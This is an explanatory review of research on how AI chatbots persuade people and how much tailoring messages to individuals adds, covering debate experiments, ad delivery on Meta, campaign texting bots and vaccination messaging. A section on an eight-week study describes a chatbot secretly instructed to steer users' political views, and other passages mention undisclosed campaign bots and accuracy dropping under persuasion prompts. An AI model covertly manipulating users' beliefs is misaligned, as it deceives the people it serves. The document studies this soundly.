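The most widely quoted figure in favour of tailoring comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 people debate online for ten minutes on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued a randomly assigned side against either GPT-4 or another participant. Some opponents received information about the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

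The table compares each kind of opponent with a human who had no personal information. The figures are changes in the odds that a participant reported higher agreement with the opponent's side after the debate.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal information | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without it | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal information | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

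The 81.2% therefore compares GPT-4 with personal information to a human without it, so it combines the effect of replacing the human with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 the information. The gain from tailoring is the ratio of the odds in the two GPT-4 groups, which is 1.812 divided by 1.219, or about 49% higher odds with personal information. The p-value for that comparison was 0.04, with only 150 people in each group, so the true gain could range from almost nothing to more than a doubling of the odds.

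Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an 81.2% increase in odds doesn't mean that 81.2% more people changed their minds. If a participant had a 50% chance of reaching a certain level of agreement after debating a human, the odds would be 1 to 1. With GPT-4 they would be 1.812 to 1, or a 64.4% chance. Salvi and colleagues also report that GPT-4 with personal information was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time, excluding cases where the two were equally persuasive.

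Later papers omit some of these details. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) reports that GPT-4 beat a human in roughly two-thirds of trials but doesn't mention that the figure excludes ties. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* gives the 81.2% figure without naming the comparison group, so readers could easily mistake it for the effect of adding personal information.

The design also makes it hard to compare the result with those of other experiments. Every participant debated, so there was no control group for measuring the total effect. People also had to argue a side they might not have held, and their opinions tended to harden towards that side in every condition except GPT-4 with personal information. GPT-4 may therefore have succeeded partly by stopping people from convincing themselves. Its advantage over a human was not significant on the topics where opinions were strongest. It is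 also unclear how GPT-4 used the personal information, since the texts it wrote with and without it were very similar on measures such as tone and analytical language.

### The largest experiment on AI persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured the gain from tailoring much more precisely. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model set up to persuade them. They could stop after two turns and still be paid, but conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

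The researchers randomly varied the model, its persuasion strategy and whether it received information about the participant. They tailored the conversations in three ways:

- In the first experiment, they added the participant's initial rating, and the participant's own explanation of it, to the model's prompt.
- In the second, they also trained models on earlier conversations, about half of which included this information and nine further facts, such as age, party and trust in AI.
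- In the second and third, a reward model used the same information to choose the reply it expected to be most persuasive.

On average, tailoring added 0.43 points, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.64. The interval excludes zero, so tailoring probably helped slightly. No method added more than one point in any of the experiments. An average gain this small also fits the earlier null results, because neither Hackenburg and Margetts nor Argyle and colleagues could have reliably detected it.

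Other changes made much more difference than tailoring. One of the eight strategies, telling the model to present plenty of facts and evidence, added 2.29 points compared with telling it to be as persuasive as it could. That was more than five times the gain from tailoring. The average total effect was 10.60 points with the information instruction and 8.34 with the basic one. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in how OpenAI had trained them after the initial stage were 3.50 points apart. Using ten times as much computing power to train a model would add an estimated 1.59 points.

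Two of the eight strategies adapt to the listener. In moral reframing, the model ties its case to the listener's moral values, and in deep canvassing it first draws out the listener's views. Both were significantly less persuasive than the basic instruction, possibly because they left less room for evidence. Across the strategies, each additional factual claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion.

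More claims also meant more errors. Under the information instruction, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The errors don't seem to have made the model more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent facts, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive.

When the researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again a month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's original persuasive effect remained. Hackenburg and colleagues also used a statistical model to predict which 500 conversations would be most persuasive, based on the AI model, instructions, training and tailoring used in each. These conversations moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who had initially disagreed.

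These are large effects for political persuasion, but the participants had signed up for a paid study. Hackenburg and colleagues question whether people would choose to discuss politics at length with a chatbot in ordinary life.

### Splitting a 10.6-point effect

These results allow a rough estimate of how much tailoring adds to persuasion. Suppose a model that has personal information and is told to use facts moves opinion by 10.6 points. Tailoring accounts for 0.4 of those points, so the model would move opinion by 10.2 without it. If the model were also told only to be persuasive, with no instruction to use facts, the effect would fall by another 2.3 points to 7.9.

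Some of those 7.9 points come from the conversation itself. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and the figure for GPT-4.5 was 52%. If we use the midpoint, 46.5%, a written message would account for about 5.4 points (7.9 ÷ 1.465) and the conversation for the other 2.5.

| Part of the effect | Points |
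|---|---|
| A persuasive written message | 5.4 |
| Holding a conversation | 2.5 |
| The instruction to use information | 2.3 |
| Tailoring | 0.4 |
| Total | 10.6 |

Tailoring makes up about 4% of the total effect, or 6% if its true value is at the top of its confidence interval (0.64 points). Without any data about individuals, a campaign using the same chatbot would still have an effect of about 10.2 points on the people who talked to it. If the whole effect faded as GPT-4o's did, between 3.8 and 4.5 points would remain after a month, with less than 0.2 points coming from tailoring.

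The split is approximate. It assumes that the parts add together, but a model might make better use of personal details in a conversation than in a written message. It also combines averages from different models. The 10.6-point average includes both tailored and untailored conversations, so the figure for a tailored one is probably slightly higher. Even so, tailoring would be a large part of the total only if it worked much better in some combination than the averages suggest.

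### Why the results disagree

The choice of comparison explains much of the conflict between the results, but not all of it. Tailored versions did better than untailored ones in the Rome advert, the two GPT-4 groups of the debate experiment and the second donation experiment.

Researchers disagree about which traits to use. Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, two of the researchers behind the advert studies, argued in a published letter that the null result for political messages was to be expected because GPT-4 had only simple demographic facts and no rich psychological profile. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed that their result did not rule out a benefit from other kinds of tailoring. But they pointed out that party, age and race strongly shape political attitudes, and that campaigns can actually obtain these facts.

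Later evidence doesn't clearly favour richer profiles. Salvi and colleagues found a gain with six basic facts, while Hackenburg and colleagues found a gain of only 0.43 points even though their models could read people's own reasons for their opinions. But the large political experiments did not test personality, so the objection still stands for personality profiles. A campaign would struggle to reproduce the conditions of the advert studies, because Matz and colleagues measured personality with a 30-question test, and models infer it poorly from ordinary conversation.

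Using personal data in a conversation added less than one point in Hackenburg's later experiments, which directly tested his earlier suggestion that it might matter more there. Argyle and colleagues did not measure this gain, because GPT-4 had the participant's details in the conversations where it argued its case, and they had no untailored version for comparison.

The debates therefore remain the main evidence that tailoring makes conversation much more persuasive. The gain may have been large because Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage. It could not include many facts, so it may have benefited more from choosing the right argument for the person. Nobody has tested this explanation, and with groups of 150, chance may have exaggerated the gain.

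Researchers also measure different outcomes. Matz and colleagues mostly asked people how persuasive they found a message, and so did Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024). In two of the four studies in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, they found that people rated political adverts matched to their personality as more persuasive. The other two studies tested whether software could produce and check such adverts automatically. But people can find a message persuasive without changing their minds. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, people who read a tailored message were 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of an untailored one to say it would persuade someone somewhat similar to themselves. However, their own opinions moved no further than those of the other readers.

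Matz and colleagues found a similar gap when they showed each participant only one version of an advert or speech. Matched versions received higher ratings but did not make people significantly more willing to spend or donate money. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that changing a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality affected trust and empathy in charity conversations but had no consistent effect on donations. It therefore treats perceived persuasiveness and attitude change as separate outcomes.

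Attitude change may not lead to action either. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between how well approaches changed attitudes and how well they got people to act. In its second study, approaches that people said taught them more also changed attitudes more, with a correlation of 0.85. The correlation between self-reported learning and action was −0.16 and not significant. The information instruction was among the best at increasing support for a petition but the worst at getting people to sign it. Tailoring may therefore rank below the information instruction only for attitudes, and its effect on action could be larger or smaller.

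Combining the existing studies does not yet resolve the disagreement. In *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) pooled 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. They found almost no average difference between AI and human persuaders (0.02 SD), although the results varied widely between studies. Only one comparison, from the debate experiment, involved a personalised AI, so the meta-analysis cannot show what tailoring adds.

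### What stronger models could change

The newest models in these tailoring experiments, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, date from early 2025. Later models have proved highly persuasive without tailoring. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven of them on 19,145 people in two experiments. The first, in August 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. The second, in November, used Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 again.

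In the first experiment, the chatbots argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Talking to a chatbot raised the share of people who agreed by 20.3 percentage points compared with a control group, while watching a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. The chatbots also argued against a $15 minimum wage and increased opposition by 13.6 points. The researchers adjusted a result from an earlier study to estimate that a human-made advert on that issue would have an effect of 5.9 points.

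These figures are changes in the share of people who took a side, so they can't be compared with average shifts on a 100-point scale. The chatbots also had more time and words than the videos, and could answer objections. Even so, an earlier study in a similar setting found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion, so newer models seem to have become more persuasive.

Chen and colleagues randomly varied the issue, the model and the use of the information instruction, but not whether the model had personal information. The benchmark therefore shows that the total effect has probably grown, but not whether the gain from tailoring has too. In the first experiment, the information instruction had no overall benefit, although its wording was the same as Hackenburg and colleagues'. With GPT-4.1, it cut the average effect across the two issues from 17.1 to 12.7 points. If the benefit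 of one instruction can change this much between models, the benefit of tailoring might too, so the older estimate of 0.43 points may no longer hold.

A stronger model could gain more from tailoring if it understood its readers better. It might find a different argument for each person, whereas GPT-4 mostly changed the presentation. But the same model would also write better untailored messages, and in a conversation it could prompt people to say what matters to them. The gain from tailoring would grow only if tailored messages improved more than untailored ones.

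*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) points out that most persuasion studies give a model the user's opinions or demographic traits, while ChatGPT and Claude can now store memories of what users have told them. Months of conversation could reveal someone's worries and way of reasoning far better than a list of nine facts. Memory might also make a chatbot more persuasive by building trust. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a study in which people whose chatbot had access to earlier conversations were more likely to see it as a friend than as a tool. To measure how much memory adds to persuasion, researchers would need to randomly switch it on or off and compare how far the model moves people's opinions.

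## What happens when targeted messages reach people through adverts, texts and chatbots

Most experiments on AI persuasion pay people to read a message or talk to a chatbot, but a real campaign has to win their attention first. People must receive a message before they can accept it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) accounts for both steps in comparing the cost of persuading voters with chatbots and with ordinary campaign methods. Tests of adverts, text messages and everyday chatbots also include both steps, and they have found much smaller effects than survey experiments, which mostly measure the second.

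### How an advertising platform chooses who sees an advert

When someone opens Facebook, many adverts compete for the same space. Meta, which owns Facebook, chooses between them using the advertiser's bid, the predicted chance that this user will engage with the advert, and an assessment of the advert's quality. This can give an advert an audience that the advertiser did not choose, as *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* explains (El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues, 2026).

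As a simplified example that ignores quality, suppose a campaign bids €1 for each like or share. Meta's software predicts that a 25-year-old woman has a 3% chance of engaging with the advert and a 60-year-old man a 1% chance. Showing her the advert is worth 3 cents on average, and showing it to him 1 cent. If the best rival advert is worth 2 cents for either of them, she sees the campaign's advert and he doesn't, although the campaign never asked for young women.

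The prediction depends partly on the advert's text, picture and linked page, so new wording can change the audience. If a different headline raised the man's predicted chance of engaging to 2.5%, he would see the advert too. Advertisers can describe the audience they want, but Meta's Advantage+ system uses the description only as a suggestion, so it may show the advert to people outside that group and withhold it from people inside. Earlier audits cited by El Fraihi and colleagues found that delivery was skewed by race, gender and political leaning even when advertisers had not selected for those traits.

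### A live test of tailored adverts

El Fraihi and colleagues tested whether tailored adverts do better in this system. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B write 780 adverts for 20 non-political Guardian articles about cities, travel and culture. For each article, each model wrote one general advert and 12 tailored ones, three each for men, women, young adults and older adults.

The three tailored adverts for each group used different methods. One matched the group's supposed way of speaking, such as informal, energetic language for young adults. Another added themes not in the article, such as nostalgia for older readers. The third used details selected from the article, so an advert about a hike might stress endurance for men and scenery for women.

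GPT-4o graded the adverts. The researchers then chose one travel article and ran its best-graded adverts on Meta. They ran four tests in the UK, on women, men, people aged 18 to 24 and people aged 55 or over. Each test compared five versions: a picture without text, a picture with general text, and the three tailored versions. Each version had a budget of €20 a day for three days. The table shows the share of people reached who liked, shared, saved or commented on each advert.

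| Audience | Picture only | General text | Matched language | Added themes | Selected details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 26% | 21% | 27% | 26% | 25% |
| Men | 21% | 22% | 20% | 24% | 21% |
| Aged 18–24 | 24% | 20% | 26% | 22% | 21% |
| Aged 55 or over | 13% | 19% | 14% | 20% | 19% |

No method of tailoring significantly increased engagement overall, but each advert reached only 482 to 816 people, so the tests could easily have missed a gain of a few points. Matched language scored six points higher than general text among both women and young adults. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large in a single comparison, but it is more likely to do so somewhere in the table's 12 comparisons between tailored and general text. The picture alone did nearly as well as matched language in both groups, so the general text may have been weak.

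Matched language significantly reduced engagement among older adults in the researchers' statistical model. In this group, 14% engaged with matched language, compared with 19% for general text and 13% for the picture alone.

Meta's software often favoured the tailored adverts anyway. Among young adults, each engagement cost €0.10 with matched language and €0.13 with general text, and Meta's simulations gave the matched-language advert an 88% chance of being the most cost-effective of the five. In every group, the cheapest tailored advert cost one to three cents less per engagement than the general one. An advertiser looking only at cost would therefore have a reason to tailor its adverts, even without clear evidence that people respond more to them.

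The researchers also asked 800 other people, 200 from each group, to choose between the four adverts with text. Men, women and young adults most often chose the general advert. Older adults preferred the advert with added themes, but thought that people like them would prefer the one with matched language, which had done badly with their age group in the live test. A campaign that chose its adverts by asking a panel could have picked a less effective one.

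Meta's testing tool divides the audience into separate groups, but within each group the software selects the people it predicts are most likely to engage, so the test is not a true randomised experiment. A tailored advert can score well because it persuades people or because Meta has found it a more receptive audience. Engagement is also a weak guide to political effects, since somebody can like a travel advert without changing any belief. The experiment used one article, one platform and three models from 2024, and is best read as evidence that tailoring by age and gender does not reliably increase engagement.

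### When the wording changes the audience

In another experiment, El Fraihi and colleagues removed all targeting instructions to see which users Meta would choose. They ran 30 identical copies of each tailored advert for 12 hours, with a budget of €10 per copy, and let Meta show them to any user in the UK. They did the same with a picture without text, for comparison. The shares below are medians across the 30 copies.

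Men made up 62.7% of the people who saw only the picture. When the advert used language meant for women, the share of men fell by just over eight percentage points, to 54.4%. Selecting details for young adults raised the share aged 18 to 24 from 40.9% to 49.1%, also about eight points. The paper's abstract reports these shifts as "up to 8%". The smaller shifts are harder to interpret, because the paper marks a rise of 1.5 points among men as statistically significant but not a rise of 4.7 points among young adults.

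This experiment didn't test a general text, so some of the change could have come from adding any words. But the audience for the advert worded for men was 64.2% male, almost ten percentage points more than for the advert worded for women. Both adverts had the same picture and link, so the difference probably came from the wording.

Tailoring the text of adverts to older people reduced the share of older people who saw them, the opposite of the intended effect. People aged 55 or over made up 14.1% of the audience for the picture alone but about 8% for the versions with matched language or added themes. The matched-language advert reached more people in total than the picture (4,826 compared with 3,748), but fewer aged 55 or over (about 390 compared with about 530, by a rough calculation from the median shares). El Fraihi and colleagues suggest that wording aimed at a group cannot overcome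 a prediction that the group will not be interested, and may reinforce it. If the flu clinic wrote a Facebook advert for pensioners, it would have to check the age breakdown of the audience to see whether the advert reached them.

These results suggest that advertisers could get around rules against selecting people by sensitive traits by writing adverts for a group and letting the platform find its members. But the method is imprecise, because even the advert that shifted delivery most towards women reached more men than women.

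### AI text messages in the 2026 US midterms

A campaign that sends text messages chooses the phone numbers, and every phone on the list should receive the message without the campaign having to win an advertising auction. Campaigns have used mass texting for years, but in the 2026 midterm elections a growing number let AI handle the replies, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026).

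A person usually writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. One seller, Convos, advises its clients to start by writing a sentence, introducing themselves and asking a question (Javaid, 2026, *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*). The company says its bot then answers within 30 seconds, in any language. Deseret News (2026) reported that the bot draws on material such as the candidate's website, past remarks and favourite talking points, and that voters can text the number again at any time during the campaign.

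The bots also record what each voter cares about, and campaigns can use the answers to shape later messages. A single conversation therefore covers the writing, delivery and profiling stages of a targeting pipeline.

Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and had about 50 by July 2026, halfway to its target for the year. Its competitors include Vector Political and Akillion, which launched IONCandidate in June with the texting company Subtext (2026). Republicans have adopted campaign AI faster than Democrats, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), and one Republican operative expected AI agents to start persuading voters by phone. But Democrats use the texting bots too. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI" but had decided to use one because it could help voters feel that somebody was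 listening.

California and North Dakota require a campaign to disclose in its first message that the voter is talking to a virtual assistant, Javaid reported, and New Jersey was considering a disclosure rule. A Convos representative said in Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* that some people have longer and more meaningful conversations when they know they are texting an AI, but described the evidence as anecdotal.

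*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the US and UK to imagine that a campaign they disagreed with had contacted them, through either a human campaigner or a chatbot. It reports that people reacted more negatively when the campaign used AI, and also when it tried to persuade them. A campaign may therefore be tempted not to disclose its use of AI where the law doesn't require it to.

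Some people in the texting industry oppose the bots altogether. Josh Justice, who runs the texting platform Peerly, told Javaid that using generative AI to communicate with voters is unethical, and that a disclaimer would help but defeat the purpose of texting. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, which serves progressive campaigns, warned that a bot could give false information, or that users could lead it to say something horrific in the candidate's voice. These risks are real, though both men have a commercial interest because their companies sell conventional texting.

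### How many people answer, and what the texts achieve

The best-documented case is Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, when a group called Defend Our Courts used a Convos bot to support the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. The group texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided, and just over 10,000 replied, or about nine in every 1,000, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). The text shown to the station said "I'm a virtual assistant standing by to answer your questions", so these voters could know they were talking to a bot. Taylor won easily, but the result cannot show how many votes, if any, came from the bot.

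Vector Political gave Javaid higher figures, saying that 5 to 10% of people respond and that 10 to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. This would produce 5 to 20 long conversations per 1,000 recipients. The company also said that it had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. That is 8 to 12 conversations per 1,000 texts, far fewer than the 50 to 100 replies per 1,000 people implied by its response rate. The figures are compatible if the company sent several texts to each person, or if many replies, such as requests to stop, never became conversations.

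A national field experiment with ordinary text messages during the 2018 midterms gives a rough idea of how much texting can raise turnout. People who received messages were 0.25 percentage points more likely to vote than a control group that received none, or 2.5 extra voters per 1,000 people (Northeastern Global News, 2026). If the Wisconsin texts had the same effect, they would have brought about 2,750 extra people to the polls. With turnout near 50%, a simple comparison would need roughly 600,000 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect this small. A campaign would need fewer if it accounted for who had voted before, but most local campaigns still don't have enough voters to find out whether their bot works.

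Changing beliefs may be harder than raising turnout. Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust* describes a field experiment by Kousser and colleagues, in which a machine-learning model identified some 148,000 conservative voters around Houston who were likely to distrust election officials. About half received videos, texts, television spots, display adverts and postcards explaining how officials protect Texas elections. Trust in elections did not rise among the roughly 6,400 people the researchers surveyed. Because the campaign did not use AI to write a different message for each voter, the experiment tests audience selection but not tailoring.

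An AI that holds a conversation might do better, but language models persuade partly by supplying a lot of information quickly, and text messages are short. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with elite debaters, including four world champions, in written conversations with British participants. The AI averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. In a later study, debaters who had practised against the AI still moved opinion by 4.1 points less than it did. When the researchers limited the AI to about 51 words per reply and slowed its replies to about human speed, its advantage disappeared.

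The limited AI was still as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters, who moved opinion by 9.7 points compared with a control group. Few campaign volunteers are likely to be that good. A texting bot can also reply faster than a volunteer, and the study did not separate the effect of shorter replies from the effect of the delay. In the same paper, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting participants to donate real money to Save the Children, so written conversation can change what people do. But these participants had agreed to talk, whereas about 99% of the voters who received the Wisconsin texts did not reply.

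Voters may give campaign messages even less attention. One Ohio voter told Javaid that she received up to five political texts a day and felt "super, super annoyed". Apple now lets people filter such messages out of their main inbox. Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, which helps Democrats with digital marketing, said that political texting worked until campaigns overused it. Bots that can answer everyone cheaply give campaigns a reason to send even more texts.

 

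### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

A company that runs a popular chatbot already has its users' attention, and it could instruct the chatbot to favour one side of an issue without telling anyone. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how well this would work in ordinary use.

They built a chatbot service with web search, voice and other common features, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used it for four weeks to become familiar with it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for the next eight weeks:

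- 1,422 people used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone.
- 1,106 people used the same chatbot without the instruction.
- 632 people also used the ordinary chatbot, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The chatbot's hidden instruction was to raise basic income only where it fitted naturally, at most once per conversation, and to add one or two sentences for or against it. The researchers chose the topic because few people hold firm views on it and it comes up easily in conversations about work or money. Participants had consented to a study in which they might encounter persuasive information, but did not know which group they were in.

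The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from about zero to 0.069. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no version of one question, the covert arguments produced a shift of 1 percentage point, which was not statistically significant, and the open conversation produced a shift of 21 points.

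The chatbot often had no opportunity to persuade people. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered the topic. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page, but by the end only 60% of the covert group had encountered the topic, and it came up in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

### The effect on people who met the topic

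The 0.034 SD is an average over everyone in the covert group, including people who never saw a word about basic income. Dividing it by the share who met the topic gives a rough estimate of the effect on those who did:

0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.057 SD

This estimate assumes that the hidden instruction had no effect on the other 40%. If it also influenced them, perhaps by changing how the chatbot discussed jobs or taxes, the estimate is too high. Velez and colleagues made a similar calculation and got 0.068 SD. They divided by 51 percentage points instead of 60, because that is how much the instruction raised the share of final-survey respondents for whom the chatbot argued its assigned side.

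Low exposure explains only a small part of the gap. The covert arguments were also much weaker when they reached people. If encountering the topic had been as persuasive as the open conversation, the covert group would have moved by 0.36 × 0.60, or about 0.22 SD, more than six times the actual effect.

One likely reason is length, since the sentences naming basic income came to a median of 54 words in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Timing probably mattered too. Participants gave their opinions immediately after the open conversation, while a covert argument might have come weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099 SD. This suggests that timing mattered, but these people may have differed from the others in ways that also affected the result.

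Repeated persuasion did not seem to increase the effect. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict how many openings each person would give the chatbot. The third with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. The models could persuade people in a separate test with dedicated conversations about basic income, where DeepSeek V3.2 moved opinion by 0.56 SD and Claude Sonnet 5 by 0.82 SD.

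A company could tell its chatbot to argue harder or more often, but users might notice. Even with the restrained instruction, people in the covert group were slightly more likely than the control group to say the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them. They were also slightly less willing to recommend or keep using it, although their actual use and trust in it did not measurably fall.

The experiment may overstate the effect of covert persuasion because Velez and colleagues picked an easy topic, paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and added features that created openings for persuasion. But it may also understate the effect, because they didn't train a model specifically to persuade or choose biased sources for its answers, and a determined company could do both.

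The experiment also tests covert persuasion, not demographic targeting. The chatbot chose which side to argue based on each person's existing opinion, but it had one instruction for each side, whatever the person's age, gender or party. Some participants had imported personal preferences from another chatbot, but the service used these in all three groups. The result therefore cannot show whether tailored arguments would have worked better.

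### Attention, exposure and control

The effect of a whole campaign depends on how many people it reaches as well as how much it moves each of them. If support for the candidate among the 10,000 people who answered the Wisconsin texts had risen by 21 percentage points, the size of the shift in the open conversation about basic income, about 2,100 more people would have supported the candidate, or 0.2% of the 1.1 million who received a text. This estimate is probably too high, because a choice of candidate is usually harder to change than an opinion on an unfamiliar policy, and some people may have replied only to complain.

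A more persuasive model would have a larger effect on the people who reply, but the campaign would need more replies to persuade many more people. With a chatbot that people use every day, the difficulty is that the conversation may never turn to the subject. In late September 2026, only about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, according to an Anthropic analysis cited by Velez and colleagues. Advertising platforms decide who receives an advert, and their predictions can work against the advertiser.

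Better tailoring does little to overcome any of these limits. Sara Fagen, a data consultant who worked in George W. Bush's White House, expects that a campaign will eventually be able to press a button and send 20 million people 20 million different campaigns (Pazzanese, 2026, *You like Ike. But AI will help campaigns figure how to ensure*). Getting 20 million people to read them is harder, but it could become easier if more of those people start asking chatbots how to vote.

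## Tailored health messages: vaccination campaigns and health disinformation

Vaccination campaigns test AI persuasion more strictly than opinion surveys do, because health agencies can count how many people get vaccinated. So far, AI chatbots have raised vaccination in some trials but not in others, and almost none of the trials isolated the effect of tailoring. The same models can also write false health claims for particular groups, but there is little evidence on how persuasive these claims are.

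### Why health agencies tailor messages

*Vaccine communication* (Nan, 2026) discusses a widely used model that gives five reasons people put off vaccination: low trust in vaccines, a belief that the disease is no threat, practical obstacles such as cost or clinic hours, a tendency to search at length for information, and little concern for protecting others. A message does little good if it addresses the wrong reason. For example, a parent who can't get time off work gains little from safety data. Some patients also need the message in another language or in simpler words.

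Political campaigns have opposing aims, and no expert can settle whom people should vote for. But doctors largely agree that older people should have a flu vaccine, so a public agency can promote it openly, and reviewers can check the agency's claims against medical evidence. The agency can also see from its records who came to be vaccinated, whereas a political campaign can't learn how anyone voted because the ballot is secret.

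The agreement has limits. Nan notes that attitudes to vaccines have become tied to political identity, and that changes to US vaccine policy under Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. have intensified the debate. Nan also reviews research suggesting that openness about a vaccine's risks may temporarily reduce acceptance but strengthens trust in health authorities. Software that revised messages based only on how many people booked a vaccination could therefore learn to leave out the side effects.

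### What tailoring achieved without language models

Ordinary reminders give a rough benchmark. The review *The Effectiveness of Digital Interventions to Increase Preventive Care Uptake* describes a study of messages from family doctors about COVID-19 vaccines. Uptake was 21.7% among patients who received no message, 23.1% with a standard message and 24% with a culturally tailored one. The tailored message therefore raised uptake by 2.3 percentage points, of which 0.9 came from tailoring, if the difference between the two messages was not due to chance.

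Rewording messages can also fail to increase vaccination. *Testing Theory-Enhanced Messaging to Promote COVID-19 Vaccination* compared standard public health messages with two kinds based on psychological theory. After four weeks, uptake was between 0.9% and 1.6% in all three groups, with no meaningful difference between them.

The timing of a message may matter more. *Harnessing conversational generative artificial intelligence and natural language processing* describes two trials in Catalonia's bowel cancer screening programme. In one, people who had collected a test kit but not returned it within 14 days received a text reminder, and 64.2% completed the test, compared with 53.7% under usual care. In the other, texts replaced invitation letters for everyone who had not initially responded. Participation did not improve, and the trial ended early. The reminder in the first trial probably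 worked because of its timing and because it went to people who had already collected a kit.

### AI-written messages that were the same for everyone

Many trials of AI health messages don't test tailoring. In *A comparison of the persuasiveness of human and ChatGPT generated pro-vaccine messages*, Xia, Song and Zhu (2025) tested only the effect of authorship. They asked 60 students in China to rate messages promoting vaccination against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes almost all cervical cancer. GPT-4 and human writers each covered 17 topics.

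GPT-4's messages scored significantly higher on four topics, including side effects and misconceptions about the vaccine. The human message about convenience scored higher than GPT-4's, and the other 12 comparisons showed no significant difference. With 17 comparisons, the result for convenience could easily be due to chance. Students rated each message on a single question, and the study did not measure vaccinations.

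In *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, Chang, Cai and Zhao (2025) randomly assigned 480 American smokers to read a serious ChatGPT message about the effects of smoking, a humorous one, or an essay on how tobacco grows. They told half of those who read about health effects that experts had created the campaign, and the other half that AI had. The serious messages made smokers rate their own health risks higher than the essay did, but none of the messages significantly increased their intention to quit. Readers rated the experts slightly more credible than AI, at 5.9 against 5.5 out of 7, but being told who created the campaign did not change perceived risk or intention to quit. The trial included no human-written health message, so it does not show whether AI writes better ones than people do.

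Chuan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Mediated Health Communication via Large Language Model–Based Frequently Asked Questions Rewriting*, tested information about joining clinical trials. They took 11 common questions from the websites of hospitals and health organisations and had GPT-4o write short, plain and sympathetic answers. They then randomly assigned 440 Americans to read either these or the original answers. Attitudes improved by 0.26 points on a seven-point scale with GPT-4o's answers and by 0.13 with the originals, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Intentions did not differ significantly, with 16% of people who read GPT-4o's answers switching to saying they would take part, compared with 18% who read the originals.

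Chuan and colleagues report larger attitude gains among Black participants and people aged 65 or over. However, the older group contained only 21 people, of whom 14 read the new answers and seven read the originals. Everyone in each condition read the same text, so even a reliable difference between groups would not show that tailoring works.

The rewritten answers may also be one-sided, even if they are accurate. The researchers prompted GPT-4o to encourage participation by giving "positive evidence", and its answers scored much higher than the originals on a measure of positive tone. One of the researchers checked the answers for accuracy, but people deciding whether to try an experimental treatment also need to know the reasons against it.

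### Tailored messages with no fair comparison

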